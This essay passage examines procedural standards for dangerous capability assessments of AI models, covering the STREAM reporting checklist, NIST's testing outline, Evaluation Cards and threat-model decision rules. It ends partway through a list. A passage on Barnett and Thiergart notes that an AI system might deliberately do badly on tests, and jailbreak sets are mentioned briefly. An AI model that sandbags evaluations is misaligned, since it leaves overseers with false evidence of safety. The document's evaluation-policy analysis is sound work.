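# Standardizing how dangerous capability assessments are conducted and reported, without prescribing the tests

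## What would be standardized and what would stay free

A dangerous capability assessment is an evaluation of whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. AI developers carry out these assessments in-house, sometimes with outside help, and each developer chooses its own tests. Under a procedural standard, developers would still choose their tests but would follow common rules for conducting, documenting and reporting the assessments. The proposal is a middle option between requiring every developer to run the same tests and having no common rules.

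Tests for biological risk show why anyone would want common rules. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run such tests with human participants. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The notes in *RSP Evaluations* report that in a later Anthropic trial, in virology, participants with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Mean scores in that trial ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with an agentic version of Mythos Preview.

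SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates the biology capabilities of models, gathered quite different evidence on one pre-release OpenAI model. It used its Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on practical laboratory work and emphasizes experiments that have gone wrong, and compared the results with those of human experts. On another question set, World Class Bio, which covers very rare expert knowledge, the model outscored every model from other companies but not OpenAI's earlier best.

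A regulator with both reports couldn't tell from the figures alone which model would be more useful to an attacker. There is no way to convert 4.3 critical failures into a share of 322 correct answers, and the results could differ because of the models, the tasks, or how much effort each tester put in. The developers' own verdicts help little because each developer uses its own scale. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to the synthesis of non-novel chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones. OpenAI uses levels such as "Critical", defined in its own framework.

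An *evaluation* is one test or set of tasks within an assessment, such as SecureBio's question set or Anthropic's trial. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry-supported nonprofit, treats an assessment as a number of evaluations followed by analysis of what their results mean for risk. The choice of evaluations should be based on a *threat model*, a description of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where the AI model would help. For example, the acquisition trial fits an attacker who is still planning, while the virology questions fit one who has started lab work and is stuck.

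*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget, repeated attempts or further training. A *baseline* is a comparison result used to interpret a score. Anthropic used a control group as its baseline, while SecureBio used a set of experts and points out that experts often answer only some of the questions. A *system card* is the public report that a developer issues with a model, and a regulator would usually have to start there. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that system cards can give little detail about how the developer reached its results.

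### Task content, conduct and report

A standard for this kind of work can take hold at three layers.

- Task content is what the model, or a person using it, has to do, together with the answer key or grading rubric. Here that means the acquisition plan and Deloitte's rubric, or the 322 virology questions.
- Conduct is how the tester runs the evaluation once the tasks exist: with or without safeguards, with which tools, for how long, with how many attempts, against which baseline, and with what decided in advance.
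- The report is what a reader who was not in the room learns about the tasks, the conduct and the results.

Rules about one layer can affect the others. Requiring a control group of people without the model in every assessment is a rule about conduct, but it also prevents developers from relying only on questions that the model answers alone. Similarly, a developer that must publish the number of attempts may make more of them to avoid reporting only one. Whether a standard prescribes the tests is therefore a matter of degree, and a sufficiently detailed rule about conduct determines the tasks.

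Full harmonization would standardize all three layers. Its main appeal is that the regulator could compare models directly and rank them, because both developers would have run the same tasks under the same conditions. Developers could also no longer pick the test on which their model looks harmless. Some of this harmonization already exists. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 as describing the Virology Capabilities Test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", and gives that model a score of 48%. The *RSP Evaluations* notes give Mythos Preview 0.574 on what is presumably the same test. These two figures look comparable, whereas the trial results and the question scores do not. But sharing the questions standardizes only the task content. If one tester allows tools or repeated attempts and another doesn't, part of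 the difference in scores comes from the testing conditions.

Pluralism leaves every layer to the developers, and the best argument for it is that nobody yet knows the right test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has noted that claims about a capability often do not match what the benchmark measures. For example, accuracy on math problems may not amount to mathematical reasoning. If a regulator required a test with that flaw, every developer would miss the same things. Using varied tests leaves at least a chance that one catches what another misses.

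The right test also depends on the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds: a relative capability assessment, which compares a new model with one that its developer has already judged safe enough to release; a bottleneck assessment, which tests for a specific skill, such as wet-lab technique, that experts believe novices lack and would need to make a weapon; and a threat simulation, in which people work through a simulated part of the attack with and without the model. For a model well behind the frontier, the relative assessment takes less effort and is usually enough. Once a model has removed every bottleneck that experts can identify, a simulation may be more suitable. Prescribing one test for both models would either waste effort on the weaker one or reveal little about the stronger one. The Forum writes that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions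 may be equally valid", but an arrangement that allows many methods has nobody to check whether the link is rigorous.

Tests also go out of date quickly. On one set of long-form virology tasks in the *RSP Evaluations* notes, models scored between 0.79 and 1.00, which leaves little room to tell a stronger model from a weaker one. A regulator that had written those tasks into a rule would now have to amend it. The capability that needs testing changes too. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want known chemical or biological weapons. Its assessment therefore focuses on whether a model can replace or speed up expert researchers, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. But developers who are free to update their tests may not do so. For that expert-level threshold,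 MCNAIR knew of no automated evaluation newer than one from May 2026, a task in designing RNA sequences.

The middle position standardizes how assessments are conducted and reported but leaves the choice of tasks open. Its supporters hope to keep results somewhat comparable without freezing the tests. The position deserves serious consideration because rules about conduct go out of date more slowly than tasks. "State how many attempts the model had" will still be a sensible rule when every model gets a perfect score on a 322-question test. The STREAM checklist takes a similar approach, covering what a developer's report should disclose.

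AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several outside evaluators have adopted voluntarily, shows how this can work. It includes questions about evaluation conditions and conflicts of interest. In its AEF-1 disclosure on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as NPR reported, SecureBio wrote that OpenAI had agreed to an evaluation period of five business days, although under AEF-1 20 or more are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four days. This disclosure helps readers judge how far to rely on the biology results, and it did not require AEF-1 to prescribe any biology questions. But it did not give SecureBio more time. A procedural standard can require only disclosure, or it can set minimum conditions that an assessment must meet to count. Only minimum conditions would have changed what happened to Astra before release.

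Standardizing how assessments are conducted and reported, but not the tests themselves, could also achieve little comparability while still hindering improvements to the tests. Two thoroughly documented assessments may still be impossible to compare if their tasks are unrelated, and the documentation may slow down the people who would otherwise be writing better tests.

### NIST's outline for a testing standard

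NIST took a version of the middle position in its *Outline* (2025), which sets out a proposed standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of AI. The document is part of a pilot project on "zero drafts", preliminary texts that NIST writes with public input and then hands to the private-sector bodies that make voluntary standards. This draft would go through the US committee INCITS/AI to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international subcommittee for AI. After that, NIST would have no more say over it than a typical contributor.

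NIST declined to prescribe methods because, it says, the field "is developing too rapidly to allow for such standardization at this point". The body of the standard would instead standardize terms, the process for setting objectives and making them measurable, and documentation. An appendix would list current methods in a catalog that NIST calls "necessarily incomplete".

NIST uses "evaluation" for any documented determination of how far something meets a set of criteria, and reserves "testing" for measurement by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Putting 322 fixed questions to a model can be testing. An expert who spends days trying to get dangerous help from the model is doing an evaluation that nobody could fully specify beforehand. NIST adds that some objectives cannot be turned into testable criteria. If that is right, even a well-chosen set of prescribed tests could cover only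 part of what a dangerous capability assessment has to establish.

NIST wants assessors to have adequate resources and independence, and organizations to check that they are measuring what they set out to measure. It gives the example of an organization that means to evaluate the security of an AI system but examines only the model, so its findings leave out the infrastructure and do not reflect the system's security. A reviewer can catch that mistake without judging which security tasks to use. NIST also wants evaluators to report what they could and could not measure, how accurate, generalizable and uncertain the results are, which circumstances affected the results, and why they made the choices they did. It expects fuller methodology sections than other fields may need.

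All of this is meant for any AI system in any sector, so it is very general. NIST writes of "appropriate" procedures and "suitable" input. Anthropic's trial and SecureBio's question set could probably both satisfy that wording as they are, but that would not help the regulator compare them.

The commenters who build or sell AI mostly liked the freedom. TechNet, a network of technology executives, praised the flexibility to design techniques for specific systems but suggested improvements. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, backed voluntary standards based on industry expertise. Hugging Face (2025), which hosts openly shared models, objected that the outline's four terms don't cover all of AI evaluation, which also includes exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. Support from companies that would have to follow the standard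 is weak evidence that it would protect other people.

The most specific requests came from the Frontier Model Forum (2025). It argued that general-purpose models need separate guidance, and compared them with a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The classifier may be probabilistic, but its inputs, outputs and risks are well understood, so one can write down in advance what to test. Nobody can do that as easily for a model that might turn out to be good at virology. The Forum therefore asked for an appendix on practices such as detailed threat modeling. It also wanted the standard to:

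- distinguish a bare model from the deployed system with its safeguards;
- make clear whether it also covers conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets a standard;
- elaborate on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what other tools already make possible;
- set out protocols for bringing in domain experts, such as virologists.

Most of these requests concern how assessments are conducted, and the Forum did not ask for a common set of tasks. Its request on marginal risk is less neutral than it looks, because the choice of comparison can change the result. A model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine but very little compared with a rival model already on the market.

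Progress since then has been slow, and the report layer has moved ahead of the conduct layer. In May 2026 NIST announced a task group for the testing draft within its AI consortium, along with a group on documentation templates and a revived group on chemical and biological security. Jesse Dunietz, who leads the agency's AI standards and guidelines group, said in slides on the project that his team was still working to draft concrete text (Dunietz, in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*). At the end of July 2026 NIST still listed only an outline for testing and repeated that the draft would not focus on specific methods. The companion draft on public documentation of models and datasets came out that month and was the pilot's first document, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

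NIST has meanwhile issued narrower guidance that follows the same pattern. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft opened for comment in January 2026, covers how to select benchmarks, run them and report the results. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which followed in August, sets out a four-stage method for organizations to build their own assessments instead of using what ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all tests".

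NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is closest to the biological case. It announces a draft that the agency released on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with a model's help, which Anthropic's trials set out to measure. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term executive agencies must now use for AI in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

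The agency still plans to use common tests in some areas, however. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that NIST would grade models in select areas on exclusive data. Developers can't train on data they haven't seen, and every model is tested on the same material. NIST evidently thinks it can prescribe task content in some areas while declining to do so in a general standard.

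The case for a procedural standard for dangerous capability assessments depends on the answers to three questions. How much can a reader still compare when two developers follow the same rules but use different tasks? What minimum protection do the rules give the public if a weak test might comply as long as it is faithfully documented? To what extent can a developer that follows every rule still choose tasks, settings and wording that make a model look safer than it is?

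## How developers' reports differ, and what a reporting checklist asks for

The report is the easiest of the three layers to standardize, because a rule about reporting doesn't restrict the developer's tasks or methods. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues released *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed checklist of 28 criteria in six categories for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The group included staff from the evaluators METR and SecureBio, and it consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. One precedent the paper cites is CONSORT, the guidelines on what researchers must report about a clinical trial.

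The checklist applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a model works through without a human participant. McCaslin and colleagues don't consider it sufficient for human trials like Anthropic's or for red-teaming, in which experts probe a model freely.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a further requirement for full credit. A report gets 1 point for meeting both, 0.5 for meeting only the minimum, and 0 otherwise. Graders apply most criteria to each evaluation separately. They count only what is in the report itself, so a developer that uses a published benchmark but leaves out the human scores gets no credit for them, even if the benchmark's own paper reports them. Developers can withhold dangerous details without losing points if an independent body attests to having seen them.

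### The six categories

Threat relevance has three criteria. First, the developer must name the capability that the test measures and describe the threat model behind it, including details such as whether the route to harm is a known virus or a novel one. For full credit, it must also explain why the test suits that capability. Second, the developer must state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, and for full credit it must give the score ranges. In a made-up example from McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting rules out expert-level skill, because science students with no more than an undergraduate degree already reach 60%. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, since choosing from a list is much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory. Third, the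 developer must provide a sample question with an answer, redacted if necessary.

Test construction and grading has nine criteria, the most of any category. They cover the number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the answer key and who checked it. If people grade the answers, the developer must give the graders' qualifications, state whether they knew which answers came from a model, and report how closely they agreed. If another AI model does the grading, the developer must identify it, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts. Readers need to know which model did the grading because automated graders can favor answers from their own model family.

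Under elicitation, the developer must state which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, and what it did to get the best performance out of the model. The minimum is a short description of prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Full credit requires much more detail, such as the limits on time and tokens (the units of text a model processes), the sampling settings and, if possible, example prompts.

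The performance criteria require a representative statistic, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and the results under other testing conditions. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be the most informative statistics, because a single dangerous answer can be enough to cause harm. In one of their invented examples, a model averages 47.3% in the standard setup and 52.6% with extra scaffolding (software that helps it work through a task). It reaches 63.7% when it also has a larger budget and the tester keeps the best of five attempts. In another invented example, human experts average 62%. If all these figures came from the same test, a developer that reported only one of the model's scores could place it well below the experts or slightly above them.

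For a human baseline, the developer must report how many people took the test, their qualifications, their scores, and the time and resources they had. To earn full credit, it must also report how it recruited and motivated them. A developer with no human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. If the model is behind the frontier, a comparison with a stronger model meets the minimum requirement. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such comparisons can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which each new model can look unremarkable because the comparison models have also improved, even as the absolute level of capability becomes concerning.

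The five criteria on interpretation usually apply once to the whole report. The developer must:

- state its conclusion about risk and connect it to the evidence;
- say which results would have changed that conclusion (for full credit, also whether it preregistered this);
- predict how performance might improve over the next three to six months;
- disclose how long the responsible team had to consider the results before release;
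- mention any notable disagreements.

The criterion on time for review concerns the company's own process, which an outsider could not infer from any test score. Reporting that time shows readers how rushed the judgment was, as does SecureBio's disclosure about its four days with GPT-6 Astra.

### A good grade for a poor test

STREAM grades reports, not the evaluations they describe. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet every criterion even if its evaluations are highly flawed, and that nobody should use the grades directly to judge whether a model is safe.

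Under the criterion on checking an automated grader, a less careful developer can score higher than a more careful one. Suppose one developer compares its grader's results with those of three microbiologists and finds close agreement, but gets 0.5 because it reports no statistic for that agreement. Another developer never checks its grader and gets 1, because briefly explaining that it had no time is enough for full credit. This is reasonable for a reporting standard, since readers of the second report know what is wrong with the test, but it would be a poor basis for a legal minimum.

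Developers can also leave things out without the grader noticing. Several requirements hold only "where applicable", such as reporting problems that came up while people took the baseline test. If a developer doesn't mention a problem, the grader has no reason to think there was one. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such omissions will often be hard to observe and may not affect the grade.

However, they think a report gives outsiders enough information for independent scrutiny only if it earns full credit on every criterion.

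### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the STREAM checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so none of the developers had ignored it.

For most evaluations, two analysts graded every criterion independently and wrote down their reasons, but only one did the initial grading of the Gemini report. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote in a few cases, and sent the results to the companies for comment. The three had all worked on STREAM itself, so they knew what each criterion meant, but their agreement is weak evidence that newcomers would give the same grades. They also note that reasonable observers could disagree with some of the grades.

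At least one report partly met 16 of 23 criteria, and at least one evaluation fully met eight of them. No report met the remaining seven. (The total is presumably 23 because some of the 28 criteria are alternatives. A test graded by people, for instance, doesn't need the criteria on automated grading.) These counts take the best example of each criterion from any of the reports, so they describe a composite that no developer published. The figures for single evaluations are lower:

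| Report | Evaluation with the highest count given by Reed and colleagues | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | ProtocolQA, questions about laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | The virology test and a set of proxy questions on weapons of mass destruction | 5 of 19 |

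The grades also varied within a single report. The o3 report met only 8 of 22 criteria for another evaluation, a set of long-form biorisk questions.

The developers often left out different information. For the Virology Capabilities Test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals. Each could have improved its report by including information that another developer already gave.

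Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with other Gemini models but left out human scores, so readers could see that it was somewhat better than its predecessors but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers. The model beat the experts on three of six tests, and its scores on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error of theirs. On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison makes the model look better relative to them than it should.

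Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers could not tell from the description whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan, or how detailed the answers had to be. One example question, redacted where necessary, would have made most of this clear.

The seven criteria that no report met included example questions, full details of elicitation, and concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. Developers may have left out some of this to keep information from attackers, keep test questions out of training data or protect commercial secrets. The missing conditions are harder to explain this way. OpenAI already had "indicative thresholds" for internal use, according to Reed and colleagues, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but not how the results would combine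 into a higher rating.

Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were comparatively detailed. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship models, or had included too little about chemical and biological tests to grade. Reporting across the industry was therefore probably worse than in the reports they graded.

### One virology test in two formats

All three developers used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio recommends the multiple-response version, in which the model must identify every correct answer on a list. In the single-answer version, it only has to pick one. OpenAI's o3 outscored its predecessor, o1, on the multiple-response version but not on the single-answer version. OpenAI used the single-answer version and reported that both models scored 59%. When SecureBio later ran both on the multiple-response version, o1 scored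 35% and o3 scored 44%.

The multiple-response version is harder partly because guessing is less likely to succeed. With five options, for example, a random guess is right one time in five on the single-answer version but one time in 31 on the multiple-response version, because there are 31 ways to select at least one option. Partial knowledge also helps less, because the model must identify every correct answer rather than just one.

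Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer version may have reached its ceiling, so that better models could no longer score higher on it. This isn't certain, because the questions changed as well as the format. OpenAI had used an early variant with a slightly different set. Chance is a less likely explanation. With 322 questions, each score has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so a nine-point gap would be unusual if the two models were equally good.

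OpenAI disclosed in its report that it used the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the report came out. Under STREAM, OpenAI would now have to acknowledge and justify such a departure from the designer's method. A careful reader would then know not to make much of the tie, but someone would still have to run the other version to find that o3 was nine points ahead.

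Comparisons between developers can mislead in the same way. Anthropic used the multiple-response version for Claude Opus 4. If it kept to that version, then Claude Mythos Preview's 0.574 in 2026, slightly lower than o3's 59% a year earlier, came from the harder test.

### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, so the 2025 grades are out of date. They appear to be the only published STREAM grades, although Reed and colleagues recommended repeating the exercise. Their impression was that reports were becoming more detailed. Documents from 2026 show how evaluators now handle the threat model, decision rule, baseline, elicitation and uncertainty.

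OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the "Critical" level of cyber capability in words. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Notebookcheck reported that the model is one level lower, at "High", for biological and chemical risk. The cyber description is a useful account of the danger and a possible starting point for a threat model, though it doesn't name a type of attacker. It is incomplete as a decision rule because two people could accept it and still disagree about which test results would have kept Astra below the threshold.

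Several 2026 conclusions use an earlier model as the baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, concludes overall that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life-sciences research, OpenAI found cyber capabilities at or below those of GPT-5.5, and it relied on GPT-5.5's existing assessment for the risk of AI improving itself. These comparisons may well be sound, but a reader who wants to know the absolute level of danger has to go back to the earlier model's assessment, and any mistake there carries over to the later ones.

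OpenAI wrote in its August update on GPT-5.6 that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound", but its o3 report had called evaluation results a lower bound on what a model might do. Both descriptions can be right if the upper bound refers only to the reasoning setting. A model at maximum effort could still do better with other tools, more attempts or further training, so STREAM requires the developer to describe these separately. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that OpenAI switched off its content filters for biological risk for SecureBio's biology tests of the same model family, so readers know that those filters did not lower the scores.

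Small details of this kind can be wrong in the published report. Six days after releasing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected "a 1M token limit" in one section to "an unlimited token budget". Anyone who had rerun that test from the original description would have wrongly limited the model to 1M tokens. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. A grade for a system card therefore needs a date, and a public list of the developer's changes lets readers tell which version the grader read.

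Reports are inconsistent in how they state uncertainty. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Those intervals apply to the model's safeguards and don't show how precisely OpenAI measured its capabilities. CAISI, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave 95% intervals in one chart of its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and standard errors in another, and explained its methods in appendices. A government evaluator has less reason than a developer to keep its methods secret, so CAISI's report may be a better guide to what is feasible than to what companies will do voluntarily.

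Even a single developer's results can be hard to compare over time. In the section of the Astra system card on harmful requests, OpenAI warns that scores from its previous cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. It reran some older models for the new card so that their scores could be compared.

### Evaluation Cards and other formats

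A checklist only works if developers fill it in. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, point out that forms which evaluators must complete by hand have not been widely adopted. Their project instead collects results that are already public and automatically fills in as much of each card as it can. They based it on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with evaluators and policymakers.

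The project's software combines descriptions of benchmarks, records of test runs and basic facts about models. It matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and attaches each score to a path with up to five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. For instance, a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH is actually its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as listed by the site Artificial Analysis. Such a path could also distinguish the single-answer virology scores from the multiple-response ones.

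Each card then shows four signals:

- Reproducibility flags missing settings that someone would need to rerun the test. The minimum is the temperature, which controls randomness, and the limit on output tokens. Tests in which the model acts as an agent need three more items.
- Completeness is the share of 28 documentation fields that contain something.
- Provenance identifies whether the developer or someone else reported the score.
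- Comparability flags results that differ by more than 5% between setups or between reporting parties.

Readers can choose a technical view or a plain-language summary. Unlike STREAM, the project gives no grades and sets no pass mark. An evaluator may leave any field empty, and the card shows that it is empty.

Reuel and colleagues applied the format to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (the paper also gives 101,955). They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. No entry for an agent test included the evaluation plan or its limits. Where both a developer and an outside party had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained on average 0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outside parties' entries.

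The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in, and no entry linked to a preregistration. These figures may understate what developers have published. The project had a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so many fields were probably empty because the software had no description to process. A developer may also have published a setting in a PDF that the project never processed. The results cover AI benchmarks in general, of which dangerous capability tests are only a small part. Even so, someone who relies on public leaderboards and databases will rarely find enough information to repeat a test.

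Outside confirmation was also rare, with only one party reporting a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. By one count, scores diverged by more than 5% in 7.2% of the pairs that more than one party had reported, but by another they did so in 94 of the 181 groups (52%) where several organizations had reported the same metric. The 5% threshold ignores sampling error, so some of these disagreements may be noise. Still, a regulator that has only the developer's score should not assume that another tester would get the same one.

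Other groups have proposed their own formats. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) presents a short summary sheet meant to make evaluations easier to reproduce, understand and hold someone accountable for. It is separate from the similarly named Evaluation Cards project. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's department for innovation and science (ISED), sets out a minimum for all evaluators: the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the exact model and settings, the limitations (including statistical uncertainty) and any conflicts of interest. STREAM has no separate criterion for conflicts of interest, but it requires the affiliations of the people who wrote the answer key and graded the answers.

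ISED expects evaluators to use templates more often but wants the templates to stay flexible, since rigid rules could encourage gaming or limit innovation. Its own list is short enough to fit almost any evaluation, but that is also a weakness, because an evaluator could supply every item without stating which results would have led to a different conclusion. All three developers left this out in 2025, among other things.

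## Stating the threat model and the decision rule before testing

A developer can say which results would have changed its conclusion only if it has worked out what danger it is testing for and how the test bears on that danger. If it works this out after seeing the scores, it can pick whichever interpretation suits it. A procedural standard could therefore require the developer to write down its threat model and a *decision rule* before testing starts. The decision rule states which results would lead to which conclusion about danger.

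### What a threat model record contains

At a minimum, McCaslin and colleagues want a threat model to name the type of attacker, the route to harm and the AI capabilities that would help. Their made-up example goes further and covers most of what a reader needs to judge a test:

| Item | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Actor | A small group whose members have at most an undergraduate science degree |
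| Resources | About $15,000 |
| Harm pathway | Making one of the pathogens or toxins that the US government controls most strictly |
| Step where the model would help | Specialized laboratory techniques, a major barrier for many such groups |
| Assumption linking the score to that step | A model that answers laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly could give PhD-level advice on those techniques |

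A threat model can easily omit the actor's resources, but they affect which capability matters. A group with $15,000 probably can't hire a trained virologist, so it would depend on the AI model for help when an experiment fails. A state weapons program already has virologists and would want something else from the AI model.

The record should also state what access the attacker has to the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* gives two examples: someone who abuses the interface that paying customers use, and someone who has stolen the model's weights but lacks the computing power or data to train it much further. It advises against assuming an adversary with unlimited resources. A tester simulating the thief should switch off the developer's content filters, because a thief wouldn't run them, but needn't retrain the model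 at great expense.

The linking assumption is the hardest item to fill in. In the example, the developer trusts troubleshooting questions because its expert consultants often describe troubleshooting as a necessary step. It also admits that the questions don't specifically cover pathogens that have been used as weapons. A reader can dispute this reasoning, but couldn't if the report gave only the test's name and a score.

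### "Declare and Justify"

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulation based on evaluations should require developers to state and defend such assumptions. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. In the usual process, as they describe it, the developer identifies ways in which a model could cause harm, designs proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer acts, for instance by not releasing it. If the model fails, the developer concludes that it is probably safe to deploy. That conclusion depends on three assumptions:

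- The developer has considered every relevant route to harm.
- A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous task.
- The testers got the model to show its full capabilities.

The assumption about proxy tasks fails if there is another way to do the dangerous task. For example, a group that pays someone else to do its laboratory work has little need for troubleshooting advice, so a low troubleshooting score would not show that the model is useless to that group.

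Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three assumptions when the danger is misuse by people. Evaluators can study the likely attackers and give themselves better access to the model than those attackers would have. The assumptions are much harder to justify for an AI system that causes harm on its own, because it might deliberately do badly on the test or use routes that no human has noticed.

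Forecasts about future models require seven assumptions, including that milder warning-sign capabilities appear before the dangerous ones and that the gap between them is long enough for testers to notice. Barnett and Thiergart don't think anyone can currently justify either of these two. To meet STREAM's criterion on predicting future performance, developers therefore have to make a claim they can support less well than a judgment about the current model.

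Under the proposal, developers would publish a list of their assumptions and justifications, except where publication would help attackers, and outside experts would review them. Development would have to stop if the list was missing or the reviewers found the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the reviewers would need to consider the assumptions very likely to hold.

The difficult case is an assumption that a developer declares honestly but supports weakly. Suppose a developer writes that it assumes troubleshooting is a necessary step because two virologists said so. The developer could get full credit for this under STREAM and still release the model. Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, reviewers would have to decide whether two virologists are enough, and the paper gives them little guidance beyond requiring high probability. The paper also argues that developers can't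 currently justify many of these assumptions, so strict reviewers would stop much of frontier development straight away. A government unwilling to do that would probably end up with lenient reviewers, who would approve what developers already do.

The paper also contains a more moderate idea that a procedural standard could adopt without the halt. Barnett and Thiergart write that if a developer can't justify its assumptions, nobody should draw inferences about the model beyond the specific tests. The developer could then report, for example, that the model answered 40% of the questions correctly, but not that the model is unable to help a novice. To make the broader claim, it would need other evidence, and without that evidence it could apply safeguards as if the model had the capability. The standard would still need a reviewer with the power to reject a claim, but rejecting a claim would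 be much less drastic than stopping development.

### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

A test that is easier than the real task, such as the multiple-choice test with a 60% threshold in STREAM's made-up example, can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability but not that it has one. Showing that it has one requires a more realistic test, such as a trial in which novices try to complete difficult laboratory work with the model's help, where success comes close to doing the dangerous thing itself.

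Tests that can only rule a capability out lose their value as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice biological-risk tests and clearly exceeded human experts. The Virology Capabilities Test was an exception. If a model does well on the other tests, its developer can't use the results as evidence of safety, but they don't show that the model is dangerous either.

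One score can lead to opposite conclusions under different decision rules. SecureBio reported that a pre-release OpenAI model scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every expert who had taken it. Imagine that two developers had each written down a rule before seeing this result:

- Developer A's rule is that a score below 60% rules out expert-level troubleshooting. It concludes that the model lacks the capability and stops testing.
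- Developer B's rule is that only a score below the expert average rules it out, and that any higher score calls for a trial with novices. It starts preparing the trial.

Both rules are clear and came before the result. But A's rule is bad because it implies that none of the experts has expert-level skill either. The same threshold made sense in STREAM's example only because science students already reached it. A standard should therefore require developers to justify their thresholds as well as state them. STREAM requires this justification only for full credit.

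When a report doesn't state what would have changed its conclusion, readers have to guess. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded stated this. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* makes this criticism of Google DeepMind, which concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities without making clear whether it thought the model was weaker than a human expert or would be safe even if it was stronger.

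Most assessments involve several evaluations, so the rule also has to say how to combine them. In another invented example, McCaslin and colleagues have a developer raise the model's risk tier if at least three of these five conditions hold:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
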